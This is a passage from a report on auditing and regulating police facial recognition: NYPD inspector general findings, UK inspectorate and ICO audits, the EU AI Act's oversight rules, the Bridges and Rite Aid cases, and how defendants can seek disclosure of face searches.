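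An auditor can partly separate these explanations by looking at crimes that the police later solved some other way. Suppose 20 of 1,000 searches produced a lead, and 15 of those leads were right. Fingerprints or confessions later solved 100 of the other 980 cases, and 30 of those culprits had a photograph in the gallery on the day of the search. The police then know of 45 people whom a search could have found, and the searches found 15 of them, or a third. If the force kept its candidate lists, the auditor can also count how many of the other 30 the software never returned, and how many it returned but the operator passed over.

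This estimate assumes that the solved cases are like the unsolved ones, but they may differ, since people who leave fingerprints may also be careless about cameras. Still, it is the closest figure to a real miss rate available from case files, and it is based on the blurred pictures and ageing custody photographs that laboratory tests mostly leave out.

Searches outside the official system are the worst gap, because sampling can't correct for entries that were never in the log.

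### New York's inspector general

The inspector general for the New York City Police Department (NYPD), an official in the city's Department of Investigation, reports on whether the police comply with the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act. The 2020 law requires the NYPD to publish a policy for each surveillance technology it uses.

The inspector general's office first reviewed the NYPD's face recognition policy in 2022 and found that it largely complied with the law but "provides minimal information about NYPD's uses of this surveillance technology", Biometric Update reports. The NYC Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD's Response to the POST Act* (2022) also criticised the police for grouping related tools in a way that limits public oversight. If one policy covers several products, a reader can't tell which rules apply to which product.

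The inspector general published a second report on 17 November 2026. According to The Chief, it again found that the NYPD largely complies with the law, but identified weaknesses in training, oversight and record keeping. These findings are compatible because the law is mainly about what the police publish, and a department can publish an adequate policy without following it.

The most quoted number from the report needs care. CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026), an article by a face recognition vendor that draws on press coverage, gives three figures for the year 2025:

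- The Facial Identification Section, the NYPD's main search unit, ran about 26,000 searches.
- The Intelligence Division, a different part of the NYPD, skipped the required supervisor's review in about a third of its own searches.
- Another unit made nearly 100 approved requests to Customs and Border Protection, the federal border agency, to search photographs outside the NYPD's collection.

CaraComp's headline claim that the NYPD "skipped 8,700 identity checks" seems to come from applying the Intelligence Division's one-third failure rate to the main unit's 26,000 searches, which gives almost exactly that number. If the Intelligence Division ran 600 searches, about 200 lacked a review. That failure rate is still bad, but it isn't evidence that the main unit skipped thousands of checks.

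The missing reviews matter because, under the NYPD patrol guide, somebody becomes a "possible match candidate" only after a software search, a visual comparison, a background investigation and a supervisor's review. Even then the person is only a lead, and the detective has to find corroboration. So if detectives received names from unreviewed searches, those names hadn't met the department's definition of a lead. CaraComp doesn't report how many unreviewed searches produced a name, the figure an outsider would most want.

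Defence lawyers had complained about the same division a year earlier. The Legal Aid Society's *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025), a letter to the inspector general, describes a unit in the Intelligence Division that found matches after the main unit had found none. The Society alleges that this unit used photographs from outside the approved collection and failed to document its searches properly, and that the police asked other city agencies to run searches the NYPD may not run itself. The letter also covers the arrest of Trevis Williams, and the inspector general included it in the November report.

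The gallery matters to that complaint. The NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026), the policy as revised in February, describes searches of a collection of arrest and parole photographs. If that search finds no match, a second search in a larger collection creates another opportunity for a chance match. If the main unit's log ends with "no match" and omits the second unit's search, a defence lawyer who obtains the log will reasonably conclude that face recognition played no part in the arrest.

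The NYPD responded that it was reviewing the report. Its record with earlier recommendations is mixed. By its own count, the inspector general's office (OIG-NYPD) received NYPD responses to 275 recommendations it issued on all subjects between 2015 and 2025. The NYPD has fully implemented 159 of them (58%), partly implemented or accepted in principle another 53, and rejected 47 (17%). The rest were still under consideration or out of date.

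### Two kinds of audit in England and Wales

In 2026, two bodies with different powers looked at the same police practices in England and Wales, which have no single official like New York's inspector general.

His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS) judges how well police forces do their work. The Home Office had asked it to inspect retrospective searches, with the support of the Forensic Science Regulator. The inspection was a chance to find out whether trained staff catch the software's mistakes.

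The inspectorate reported in November 2026 that some investigators didn't know that a result isn't evidence. It couldn't have learned this from a search log. A log can show that an operator passed a name to a detective with the standard warning attached, but somebody has to talk to the detective, or read what he wrote next, to learn whether he understood the warning.

The other body, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), enforces data protection law and audits whether a force has a lawful basis for its searches, clear responsibility for them, and adequate safeguards. In audits published in March 2026, the ICO found both good practice and things to improve in Leicestershire's retrospective searches and Essex's face recognition. In August it brought together its findings from five forces. The forces accepted all 107 recommendations at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's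 *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*. Deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said that "significant improvements are still needed".

Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that compliance was higher for live use than for retrospective searches. The Information Commissioner's audit of the Metropolitan Police fits this pattern, as 18 of its 29 recommendations concerned retrospective searches. Live use is probably more compliant largely because it is more visible. A retrospective search takes a few minutes at a desk and nobody outside the building knows about it, while a live deployment involves a van, a set date, a senior officer's authorisation and often campaigners watching from the pavement.

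Retrospective searches therefore look like the better place to spend an auditor's time, although live cameras get most of the public argument.

The number of recommendations is a poor measure of how badly a force is doing, because one might be to add a missing date to a form and another to stop using unlawfully kept photographs. A force that accepts a recommendation has also only promised to act on it. A useful follow-up would be to draw a fresh sample of searches a year later and see whether the files had changed.

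A data protection audit also does not establish how accurate police face recognition is, which is what people care about most. In the ICO's own research, 53% of people named accuracy as a top factor in regulating its use, ahead of officer training (35%) and safeguards against bias (33%). An auditor can confirm that a force has a policy on accuracy, a named person in charge of it and a record of every search without learning how many of the matches were right. Finding that out requires following the outcomes of cases, which a data regulator has less reason to do than a policing inspectorate.

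### What forces publish about live cameras

An outsider with no right to see case files can still learn a fair amount from published figures on live deployments, though even the basic facts take some work to assemble. Jacques (2025), in *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*, reports that the consultancy Leapwise Advisory collected data from every force in England and Wales and counted 613 deployments by ten forces between 2015 and late September 2025, with 13.3 million faces scanned. More than three-quarters of the deployments took place in 2024 and 2025. In the first nine and a half months of 2026, the Metropolitan Police alone scanned about a third as many faces as that ten-force total.

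The number of forces is hard to establish. POST put it at 13 in March 2026. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* has 12 entries, but two of them are pairs of forces, so the total is 14. Bedfordshire also lent its vans to Cambridgeshire for use in Peterborough. When forces share equipment, the published record should show whose watchlist and threshold they used and who is accountable for a false alert.

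The forces' figures vary in how useful they are to an outsider. No one outside Essex Police can check its finding of no ethnic disparity, for example, without knowing the make-up of its watchlists. The Metropolitan Police's record is more useful because it has a separate row for each deployment.

A log with a separate row for each deployment allows tests that a yearly total doesn't. The Metropolitan Police's 17 false alerts in 4.6 million faces is a rate of about one per 270,000. At that rate, only about one in 400 deployments that each scan 20,000 people should produce two or more false alerts. Across some 230 deployments of that size, one such day would be unremarkable. Three such days would suggest a problem specific to those days, such as low sun, a badly placed camera or an unusually poor watchlist.

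Comparing one force with another is harder. The Metropolitan Police's cameras produced about 200 times as many alerts per face in 2026 as the British Transport Police's did in the railway trial, and outsiders can't tell why from the published totals. They could compare forces properly if every force used the same format and added to every row the size of the watchlist, the kinds of people on it and the age of their photographs. The oversight body that the UK government plans would be a natural choice to set that format.

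### Mobile Fortify

Far less is on the public record about US immigration agents' use of face recognition. Mobile Fortify is a phone app that lets officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection photograph somebody's face in the street and search government records for a name. It became public in June 2025, when the news site 404 Media reported on leaked emails. According to an internal document that the site obtained later that year, people can't decline a scan, and the government keeps the photographs, including those of US citizens, for 15 years.

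Official information followed slowly. In January 2026, the Department of Homeland Security named NEC as the app's supplier in its list of AI systems and dated the app's use from May 2025. Illinois and Chicago sued the department the same month, alleging in their complaint that the app had been used in the field more than 100,000 times.

That number can't substitute for the British figures. To judge the app, an outsider would need to know how many of the scans returned a name, how many of those names were right, what threshold was used, and which gallery was searched. Officers also scan people one at a time, so the share of correct results depends heavily on whom they choose to stop.

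Agencies may also differ in how much weight they give a match. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said in 2025 that ICE officials had described a match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status, which could outweigh a birth certificate. Under police policies in New York and Britain, a match is a lead that needs other evidence to support it. If ICE officers follow the rule Thompson described, they may disregard the evidence most likely to expose a false match.

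In a court case reported by 404 Media in January 2026, an agent testified that the app had returned two different names for the same woman in Oregon. At least one of the names had to be wrong, which anyone could see without access to the software. An auditor with the app's logs could search for every case in which officers scanned one person twice within a few minutes and got different names. The count would give a minimum number of errors, since the app could also return the same wrong name both times.

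## What the law requires of operators and overseers

An auditor can read only the records that a police force keeps, and what a force must keep depends on where it is. The law can impose duties at five points: when police seek permission to use face recognition, when they test it, when people review its matches, when staff record a search, and when the force reports to somebody outside it. The European Union's AI Act covers all five, though most of the relevant rules don't apply yet. England and Wales have no statute on face recognition, so judges have had to work out what general laws on human rights and equality require. In the United States, most of the rules come from states, cities and legal settlements.

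### Which EU rules apply in December 2026

Article 5 of the EU AI Act restricts police use of live face recognition. It has applied since 2 February 2025, as have all the Act's original prohibitions, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Article 14, on human oversight, and Article 26, on the duties of organisations that use high-risk systems, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amendment took effect that postponed them to 2 December 2027 for law enforcement systems, according to the National Law Review.

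Police forces that already have a system may have longer to comply. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the transitional rules, under which the Act covers a high-risk system already in service on the start date only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities must eventually comply even without such a change, and a SAIG timeline written before the amendment gives their deadline as 2 August 2030. A force that installs new software in November 2027 could therefore have almost three years before Articles 14 and 26 apply to it.

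The specific duties on retrospective searches, which an auditor would find most useful, are at least a year away. In the meantime, data protection law already allows EU police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary.

### Permission to search

Article 5 bans police from using live face recognition in public places except for three purposes, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya sets out in its copy of the Act:

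- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying a suspect in one of the serious crimes on the Act's list, if the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years

The list includes murder, rape and armed robbery, but not shoplifting. A country must pass its own law before its police can use any of these exceptions. Police may then use the cameras only to confirm the identity of somebody they are specifically looking for. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 35* explains that a judge or an independent authority must authorise each use, normally in advance. In an emergency, police can switch the cameras on first but must ask for authorisation within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete the results. A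 typical British deployment, with a van on a high street and thousands of people on the watchlist, would be very hard to fit into these rules.

Article 26 requires police who search stored images for a suspect to request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours (European Commission, *Article 26*). It exempts searches for "the initial identification of a potential suspect" if they are based on verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. Police are attempting an initial identification when they search a CCTV still of an unknown thief against custody photographs. Most of the searches behind the American wrongful arrests were of this kind, so they wouldn't have needed authorisation under EU law. The rule would mainly cover later searches, such as looking through a week of station footage for a suspect whose name the police already know.

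Other parts of Article 26 do cover initial identifications. Police may not use the software in an untargeted way, with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. They also may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone "based solely on the output". A match plus a line-up would probably satisfy that wording, though not the stricter rules of the Detroit settlement.

In England and Wales, the main authority on whether police may use live face recognition is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, brought the case after South Wales Police used live cameras near him twice in Cardiff, once during the Christmas shopping season in 2017 and once at a protest in 2018. The Court of Appeal found that the force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom they could put on a watchlist and where they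 could place the cameras. One watchlist category covered people about whom the police wanted intelligence, which could mean almost anyone. The court didn't find live face recognition unlawful in itself, and it rejected the argument that the force's use had been disproportionate.

The Metropolitan Police rewrote its own policy in September 2024, and in April 2026 the High Court upheld it. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) describes three situations in which the policy allows live cameras:

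- at crime hotspots, or places where missing people are likely to be
- to protect major events and critical infrastructure
- where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be at a particular location

The claimants were Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, and Shaun Thompson, a community worker. They argued that hotspots could cover so much of London that officers could in practice put cameras wherever they liked. The judges disagreed. They read "operational experience" in the policy to mean the force's accumulated evidence about crime rather than one officer's hunch, and they concluded that the policy had fixed the faults the Court of Appeal found in *Bridges*.

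A ruling of this kind has little to do with accuracy, as Thompson's own experience shows. In February 2024, cameras near London Bridge matched him to his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers questioned him and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. Clear rules about who goes on a watchlist wouldn't have prevented the mistake, because it would have happened even if his brother belonged there. The claimants also didn't challenge the policy's proportionality, and *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) argues that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. The claimants planned to appeal, according to *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026).

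The government now wants to put a permission rule into statute. Police could use face recognition only "when officers believe wanted people could be present in an area", according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). That is nearly always true in a busy town centre. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, has said she wouldn't expect police to use the cameras over an unpaid parking fine, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. But many offences fall between an unpaid parking fine and the EU's list of serious crimes, and the announcement doesn't specify how serious an offence must be.

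American states limit police use of face recognition in different ways. Montana's 2023 law requires a warrant, so police must persuade a judge that there is probable cause before they search for a face. Massachusetts has required a court order since 2021, which police can get by showing only that the search is relevant to a criminal investigation. Both laws make exceptions for emergencies. Maryland's law, in force since October 2024, limits searches to a list of serious crimes and bans live use.

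A warrant requirement controls how often and why police search, but it does little to make any one match more reliable. This is because the judge reviews the reasons for the search before anyone knows whom the software will return. Limiting searches to serious crimes has a more predictable effect on false leads. If the limit halved the number of searches, it would roughly halve the number of false leads, though the remaining ones would put people under suspicion of worse crimes.

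### What *Bridges* requires police to test

The equality law part of the *Bridges* judgment matters most to anyone who sees only a system's outputs. The public sector equality duty requires public bodies in Great Britain to consider how their work might discriminate. South Wales Police used software from NEC. An NEC witness told the court that the training data had roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnic groups, but the company wouldn't disclose the details because they were commercially confidential.

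The Court of Appeal accepted that a company might have good reasons for secrecy. But the duty belongs to the police, who can't hand it to a supplier, and the force had never satisfied itself that the software was free of unacceptable bias. It could have tested the software itself or had somebody independent do it. The force broke the law by not finding out whether the software was biased, though the judges didn't conclude that it was.

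One of South Wales Police's two arguments in its defence was that it had looked at its alerts and seen no sign of bias. The court rejected this because the system immediately deleted the data of everyone who didn't match, so nobody knew the sex or ethnicity of the people who had walked past. Suppose 65% of the false alerts are for men. That could be a sign of bias if half the passers-by were men, but not if 65% were. Alert records alone can't distinguish these cases, so the force needed a test with known participants.

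The force also pointed out that officers checked every alert. The court considered this insufficient, partly because people make mistakes about identity too. Criminal courts have long warned juries that an honest and convincing witness can identify the wrong person. The equality duty also concerns what a public body considers before and while it acts, so the chance that an officer will catch an error later doesn't satisfy it.

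*Bridges* therefore makes black-box testing a practical necessity for British police, who usually can't see the training data and can't use that as an excuse. The National Physical Laboratory's work with 401 volunteers is the kind of test the judgment calls for. But the duty concerns process and doesn't set a standard of accuracy or fairness that a system must meet. A force could commission a good test, find a gap between groups, consider it carefully and carry on. Police chiefs carried on using the Police National Database after learning of its bias, though a court might find that they hadn't considered the results carefully enough.

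The 2026 case brought by Thompson and Carlo didn't settle whether police face recognition software is fair. They made no claim under the equality duty, and the judges said the risk of racial discrimination was "no more than faintly asserted", according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*.

The government has promised that the new law will require independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. This would improve on a duty that somebody has to go to court to enforce. The law would also need to define what counts as a pass. In its announcement, the Home Office describes the algorithm it has bought for retrospective searches as "without bias", which overstates the laboratory's results.

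Under a Washington State law passed in 2020, a public agency that uses face recognition must require the vendor to provide an interface through which independent testers can measure the software's accuracy and compare it across groups. The vendor doesn't have to reveal its code or training data. If a test finds a material and unfair difference between groups, the vendor has 90 days to develop and implement a plan to reduce it. The agency must also test the software in the conditions in which it will operate before it can contribute to decisions with legal effects.

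Under Washington's law, the vendor has to act only if it accepts, "acting reasonably", that the test was valid. This is a weakness, because a company that dislikes a result can dispute the method, and small samples will often give it grounds to do so. A regulator or court would be better placed to settle such disputes. Still, the law gives outsiders the access they need, which *Bridges* doesn't, so a British police force that wants to test its software has to negotiate for access in its contract.

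The AI Act puts much of the burden on the company that makes the system, which will have to examine its training data for possible bias once the high-risk rules apply. Police forces will have smaller duties under Article 26. Where they control the input images, they must make sure that these are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A force that used blurred stills far below the quality in the supplier's instructions would struggle to show that it had done this. Forces must also monitor the system, and if they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and tell the supplier and the authorities.

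### The Rite Aid order

In the main American case about private use, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in December 2023 of using face recognition recklessly in hundreds of its shops between 2012 and 2020. The company had built a gallery of tens of thousands of people it suspected of shoplifting or other trouble. Many of the pictures were poor CCTV images or photos that staff took on their phones. When the software matched a customer, employees received an alert on their phones, and they followed people around the shop, told them to leave, searched them, or called the police. According to the complaint, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

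The FTC alleged that Rite Aid hadn't tested the software's accuracy before using it, had barely trained staff, had let them add low-quality images, and hadn't properly tracked false alerts. One supplier's contract expressly gave no assurance that results would be accurate. The complaint also alleged that false matches were more likely in shops in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

Over five days, the system produced more than 900 alerts for a single person in its gallery, at more than 130 shops from New York to Los Angeles. Nobody could have visited all those shops in that time, so at least most of the alerts had to be wrong. A company could find this from its system's outputs alone by sorting the log by name, without test photographs or access to the algorithm.

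Rite Aid settled, while disputing the allegations, so no court tested them. The order banned the company from using face recognition for security in its shops for five years and made it delete the images it had collected, along with any algorithms developed from them. If it ever used such a system again, it would have to:

- test for accuracy and bias before starting, and at least once a year afterwards
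- train the staff who act on alerts and set standards for image quality
- tell people when it added them to a gallery, and investigate their complaints
- stop using the system if it couldn't control the risks to customers

That last condition matters more than the five-year ban because it makes permission to keep using a system depend on test results. The condition will never apply to Rite Aid, which closed its last shops in October 2025. The order doesn't bind any other company, although the FTC can use the same law against unfair business practices in other industries. A shop that runs face recognition without testing it now has little excuse for not knowing the risk, but whether that worries its managers depends on how likely the FTC is to bring another case.

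Britain's planned private-sector code could make the rules clearer by setting them before anybody complains. The Home Office wants the code to cover businesses, including shops, that use face recognition to tackle crime, but it hasn't explained how it would enforce the code.

### Review by people

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the supplier must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, overrule it, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

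For face recognition that searches for people at a distance, the law also requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it. This rule is stronger than the one most police forces follow, but it has two weaknesses.

The two people the rule requires can include the person who ran the search, according to the recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, so the rule may add only one more person. The Act uses the word "separately" but doesn't require anyone to hide the operator's answer from the second person.

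More seriously, countries can pass laws exempting police, migration and border authorities from the requirement for a second opinion if they consider it disproportionate. These authorities can arrest, detain or deport people because of a match. An exemption might be justified at a border gate that handles thousands of travellers an hour, but most gates perform one-to-one checks, to which the rule doesn't apply anyway. A detective with a single suspect could probably wait for a second opinion.

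Washington State requires "meaningful human review" where face recognition contributes to decisions with legal effects, and defines this as review by trained people with the authority to change the decision. Maryland and Washington bar police from treating a match as the only basis for probable cause, the standard of evidence for an arrest. Maryland police need additional, independently obtained evidence, which protects people better than having someone look at the same photographs again.

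### Does a required human check make anyone safer?

Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, made the best-known case against these requirements in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed software, because officials can answer any criticism by saying that a person makes the decision. The operator then takes the blame for the software's faults instead of the agency and the supplier.

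People who defend live face recognition point to human review. In the Home Office's announcement of its new law, Neil Basu, a former head of Counter Terrorism Policing, cited "a real police officer making the final decision" as one reason for confidence, along with legal safeguards and independent oversight.

For face recognition, Green's claim about ability looks too strong. The untrained volunteers in the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues caught about four in five false matches even in the hardest band. Human review that catches that many false matches is worth keeping until there is something better to replace it.

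The claim about legitimacy is better supported, and the same experiment can test it. A force might accept a threshold that allows one false match in 1,000 comparisons, instead of one in 100,000, because a person will review the results. After that review, it would still have about nine times as many false matches as a force with the stricter threshold and no reviewer.

This shows how a safeguard can leave people less safe if it becomes the reason for relaxing another one. This may have happened with the Police National Database, where police chiefs restored a lower threshold and the Home Office defended the system by pointing to its human checks. The Court of Appeal had already rejected that kind of defence in *Bridges*, at least as an answer to the duty to look for bias. Replacing reviewers with a strict threshold would also have drawbacks, because it would lose true matches on poor images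 and let through some false ones, most of which a reviewer would have removed.

One argument for human review is that it makes a specific person responsible. A named officer who accepted a match can explain it to a court, face discipline or be sued, and software can't. The argument has merit, but holding someone responsible doesn't always give the injured person a remedy. Porcha Woodruff, for example, sued over her arrest in Detroit and lost. The blame can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. An operator given two minutes to review 20 lookalikes fits that description, while the manager who set the threshold and the workload may never have to answer for either.

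Supporters also reply that lawmakers can strengthen the check, and the evidence supports them. For example, a law could require reviewers to record a decision before they see the score, but few laws require anything similar. Article 14's requirement that reviewers stay aware of automation bias is one of the weaker remedies, since warnings alone have had little effect in experiments.

Green proposes requiring agencies to produce evidence that human oversight works before they may rely on it. Without such evidence, a legal requirement for human review mostly just requires somebody to be present. Producing it for face recognition would take fairly little work. A regulator could require each force to plant a few hundred known false matches in its reviewers' queue every year and publish the share they accepted. A force whose reviewers accepted 5% could then cite human review as a safeguard, while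 one whose reviewers accepted 40% would have to tighten its threshold or retrain its staff.

### Records and reports

Article 26 will require EU police to record every retrospective search in the relevant police file and to show the file to the data protection authority on request, except for sensitive operational details. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Six months is much too short for finding wrongful arrests. Kimberlee Williams's case took almost five years to become public, and by then a log kept for only six months would be gone. National governments can and should set a longer period.

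EU police will also have to send the authorities an annual report on their retrospective searches. The Act allows a report to combine several deployments, which would make it hard to spot a bad camera or a careless unit. Reporting duties already apply to live use in any country that has chosen to permit it. Police must notify the authorities of each use, and the national authorities report to the European Commission every year.

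Massachusetts has a rule that is more useful to outsiders. Police there must document every search request, including the reason, the database and the number of matches returned. These documents are public records, and police must send them to a state office every three months. The office publishes totals for each police department once a year. Outsiders can see from these totals which departments search most, but not how many of the matches were correct.

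A reporting rule works only if the police report all their searches. A 2022 New Orleans ordinance allowed police to use face recognition to identify particular suspects in violent crimes and required them to report to the city council. The Washington Post found in 2025 that for about two years officers had also been receiving live alerts on their phones from a private camera network, and hadn't disclosed them in those reports. The council learned of the alerts from journalists. A rule that let the council inspect the camera operator's server, or at least compare its alerts with the police reports, would have been more likely to reveal them.

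In England and Wales, data protection law requires police to log who consulted personal data and when, but in 2025 Parliament removed the requirement to log the reason. Whether an auditor can find out why an officer ran a search therefore depends on the force's own policy. The Metropolitan Police also publishes its detailed record of live deployments as a matter of policy, so it could publish less without breaking any statute on face recognition.

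### A single watchdog for England and Wales

In its consultation response, published on 4 November 2026, the government promises to change much of this. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) commits ministers to a statute that gives police and other public bodies specific powers and obligations. A new independent body would take over the work of the existing overseers and have added powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. In extreme cases it could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force from using the technology. A statutory code of practice would set out the detailed rules for police.

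The consultation drew 1,261 completed online responses and 588 by email, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), and the plan would go through Parliament as part of the Police Reform Bill. It would cover England and Wales, but it is not binding until the bill passes.

Few critics object to having a law, but they dispute how much it should forbid. Big Brother Watch's *Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) complains that the technology has spread through police forces and private companies without any specific legislation, and says a legal framework is urgently needed. TechRadar reports that privacy groups call live cameras "an indiscriminate tool" because they scan everyone to find a few people. In June 2026, digital rights groups sent the Home Office a joint letter listing what they regard as the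 minimum protections, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026). People who object to scanning crowds at all won't be satisfied by a rule that lets police scan wherever wanted people could be present.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner and one of the existing overseers, supports the plan but has published a long list of what it leaves out. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), Webster asks how the law will define necessity and proportionality, who will decide whether a particular product works well enough, whether the new body will have the money and expertise it needs, and how anyone will enforce the rules on businesses. Webster has also seen police forces follow different practices at recent live deployments, which a common standard might fix.

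Webster's question about what will go into the statute and what into the code may matter most. In *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, Gikay (2026) recommends putting the general rules, the oversight arrangements and the key safeguards into an act of Parliament, and the details for each technology into secondary rules. This makes sense because the technology changes faster than Parliament can legislate. But a minister can usually change a code more easily than an act. If the duty to test for bias, the limits on watchlists and the watchdog's right to see logs appear only in the code, a future government could weaken them with little debate.

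Without evidence of failure, the watchdog could hardly persuade a court to grant an injunction against a force, and for retrospective searches most of that evidence is in case files. The right to draw its own sample of searches and follow them to their outcomes would therefore help the watchdog more than the power to seek an injunction. Webster asked for audit and inspection powers in response to the consultation. The government has promised compliance powers, which may or may not include them.

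The table compares the main duties as they stood in December 2026.

| Duty | EU AI Act | England and Wales | American examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Live: three purposes, with authorisation for each use. Retrospective, from December 2027: authorisation within 48 hours, but not to identify a suspect for the first time | Live: a force policy with clear limits on who and where | Montana: warrant. Massachusetts: court order. Maryland: serious crimes only |
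| Testing | From December 2027, mostly the supplier's duty | The force must satisfy itself about bias | Washington: vendor must allow independent tests |
| Review | From December 2027, two people, but countries can exempt police | Force policy | Maryland and Washington: no probable cause from a match alone |
| Records | From December 2027, an entry in the police file and logs for at least six months | Logs of who consulted data and when | Massachusetts: a public record of every search request |
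| Reports | Live: notice of each use. Retrospective, from December 2027: annual report | Force policy; watchdog planned | Massachusetts: totals published yearly |

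## How a person can challenge a match

A person can't challenge a wrong match without knowing about it. In a criminal case, whether they find out depends on what the police wrote down and what prosecutors hand over. Someone thrown out of a shop or stopped at a passport gate has no prosecutor to ask, and in Europe has to rely mainly on data protection law.

### How a search disappears from the record

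After a man robbed a phone shop in Rockville, Maryland, in February 2023, police ran a face search on a camera still, which led them to Craig Johnson. His lawyer asked for the State's evidence but didn't learn of the search until nearly a year later, eight days before the trial. According to Nazarian's (2025) appeal judgment in *Craig Donnell Johnson v. State of Maryland*, the shop assistant, who hadn't identified Johnson before the trial, identified him in court and said she was 100% certain. The detective confirmed that he had developed Johnson as a suspect, but nobody asked him how. The jury convicted Johnson without hearing about the face search.

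A lawyer can look for gaps in the account of how police identified a suspect. A police report may go from camera footage to a name without explanation, or list an intelligence centre as the source of the name. A line-up may include a man with no known connection to the crime.

The lawyer should also ask whether anyone outside the investigating unit ran a search. In *People v. Ahmed*, a 2025 New York case, a fire marshal ran the search and emailed the results to a police detective. internetcases' *Facial recognition missteps lead to dismissal in New York criminal case* reports that the fire department used Clearview AI and that a digitally altered photograph later went into a line-up. In Trevis Williams's case, the detective credited the match to the main search unit, but the Legal Aid Society says the police department's electronic case records showed it came from the Intelligence Division.

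While waiting for answers, an accused person should collect phone, bank and work records for the day of the crime, because their statement alone may not be enough. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports that police used the match itself to counter Dillon's account that he had been more than 300 miles away.

### What to ask for

| Request | What it could show |
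|---|---|
| The original probe and every edited copy | Whether the face was clear enough to compare, and whether editing changed it |
| Every search, including those that found nobody | How many attempts it took to produce this name |
| The full candidate list, with scores and ranks | Whether other people scored as high or higher |
| The threshold and the scale of the scores | Whether the software would have reported a match at all |
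| The software's name and version | Which test results apply, and which copy an expert needs to run |
| Error rates for similar images and for the person's ethnic group, sex and age | Whether a good average hides a much worse rate for people like the accused |
| The size and sources of the gallery | How many lookalikes it could contain |
| The reviewers' notes and training | Whether they had doubts, and whether they saw the score before deciding |
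| Other suspects, and why police dropped them | Whether the police stopped looking once they had a name |

The lawyer should also check whose face the police searched for, because it may not have been the culprit's. In a Washington, DC, shooting case from July 2026, police searched Clearview AI with footage from the scene, then used the picture Clearview found to search their own mugshot database, which returned Marquis Foster. If the first search had found a lookalike, the second would probably have given the lookalike's mugshot a very high score, which would show only that the two pictures were of the same person. The judge told prosecutors to give the defence more information about the process, according to Biometric Update's *Judge orders disclosure of Clearview AI role in DC facial recognition arrest*.

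In England and Wales, prosecutors must disclose unused material that might reasonably be thought capable of undermining their case or helping the defence. A candidate list that ranks someone else above the defendant would seem to meet this test.

### *State v. Arteaga*

The leading American ruling on these requests arose from a robbery in West New York, New Jersey, in November 2019. A man hit a shop employee with a pistol and took $8,950. Police sent a still from the camera footage to a state intelligence centre, which found no match and offered to try again with a better picture. Detectives instead sent all their footage to the New York police. An officer there chose a still, ran a search, and named Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". The employee and the shop's manager then each picked Arteaga from a set of photographs.

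Arteaga's lawyers asked for 13 items, including most of those in the table, the software's source code, and its results in NIST's tests. They didn't ask for the threshold or for error rates by group, so a lawyer who copies their list should add both.

Prosecutors supplied two of the items, the matched photograph and the top ten candidates with their scores. The trial judge refused to order them to provide the rest. She reasoned that the prosecutors did not control the New York police, and that the search had produced only a photograph, while the witnesses had provided the grounds for arrest.

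The appeal court disagreed and ordered disclosure of the other 11 items, including the source code. The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023) treats the New York police as part of the prosecution team because they ran the search at New Jersey's request. The judges also thought the records could help Arteaga challenge the witnesses' identifications, criticise the investigation or point to another suspect. If the software had found the wrong man, the witnesses would have been choosing from photographs that did not include the robber. Prosecutors argued that the records were only "potentially exculpatory", but the court replied that nobody could know whether they would help Arteaga without seeing them.

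The court still allowed the witnesses' identifications as evidence. It held that the reason police put a suspect in a line-up is irrelevant to whether the line-up was fair, as long as he doesn't stand out. The Notre Dame experiment with lookalikes is a good reason to doubt this.

Arteaga won, but prosecutors said they couldn't supply the information, according to Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024). By then he had spent nearly four years in custody.

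### Disclosure after *Miles*

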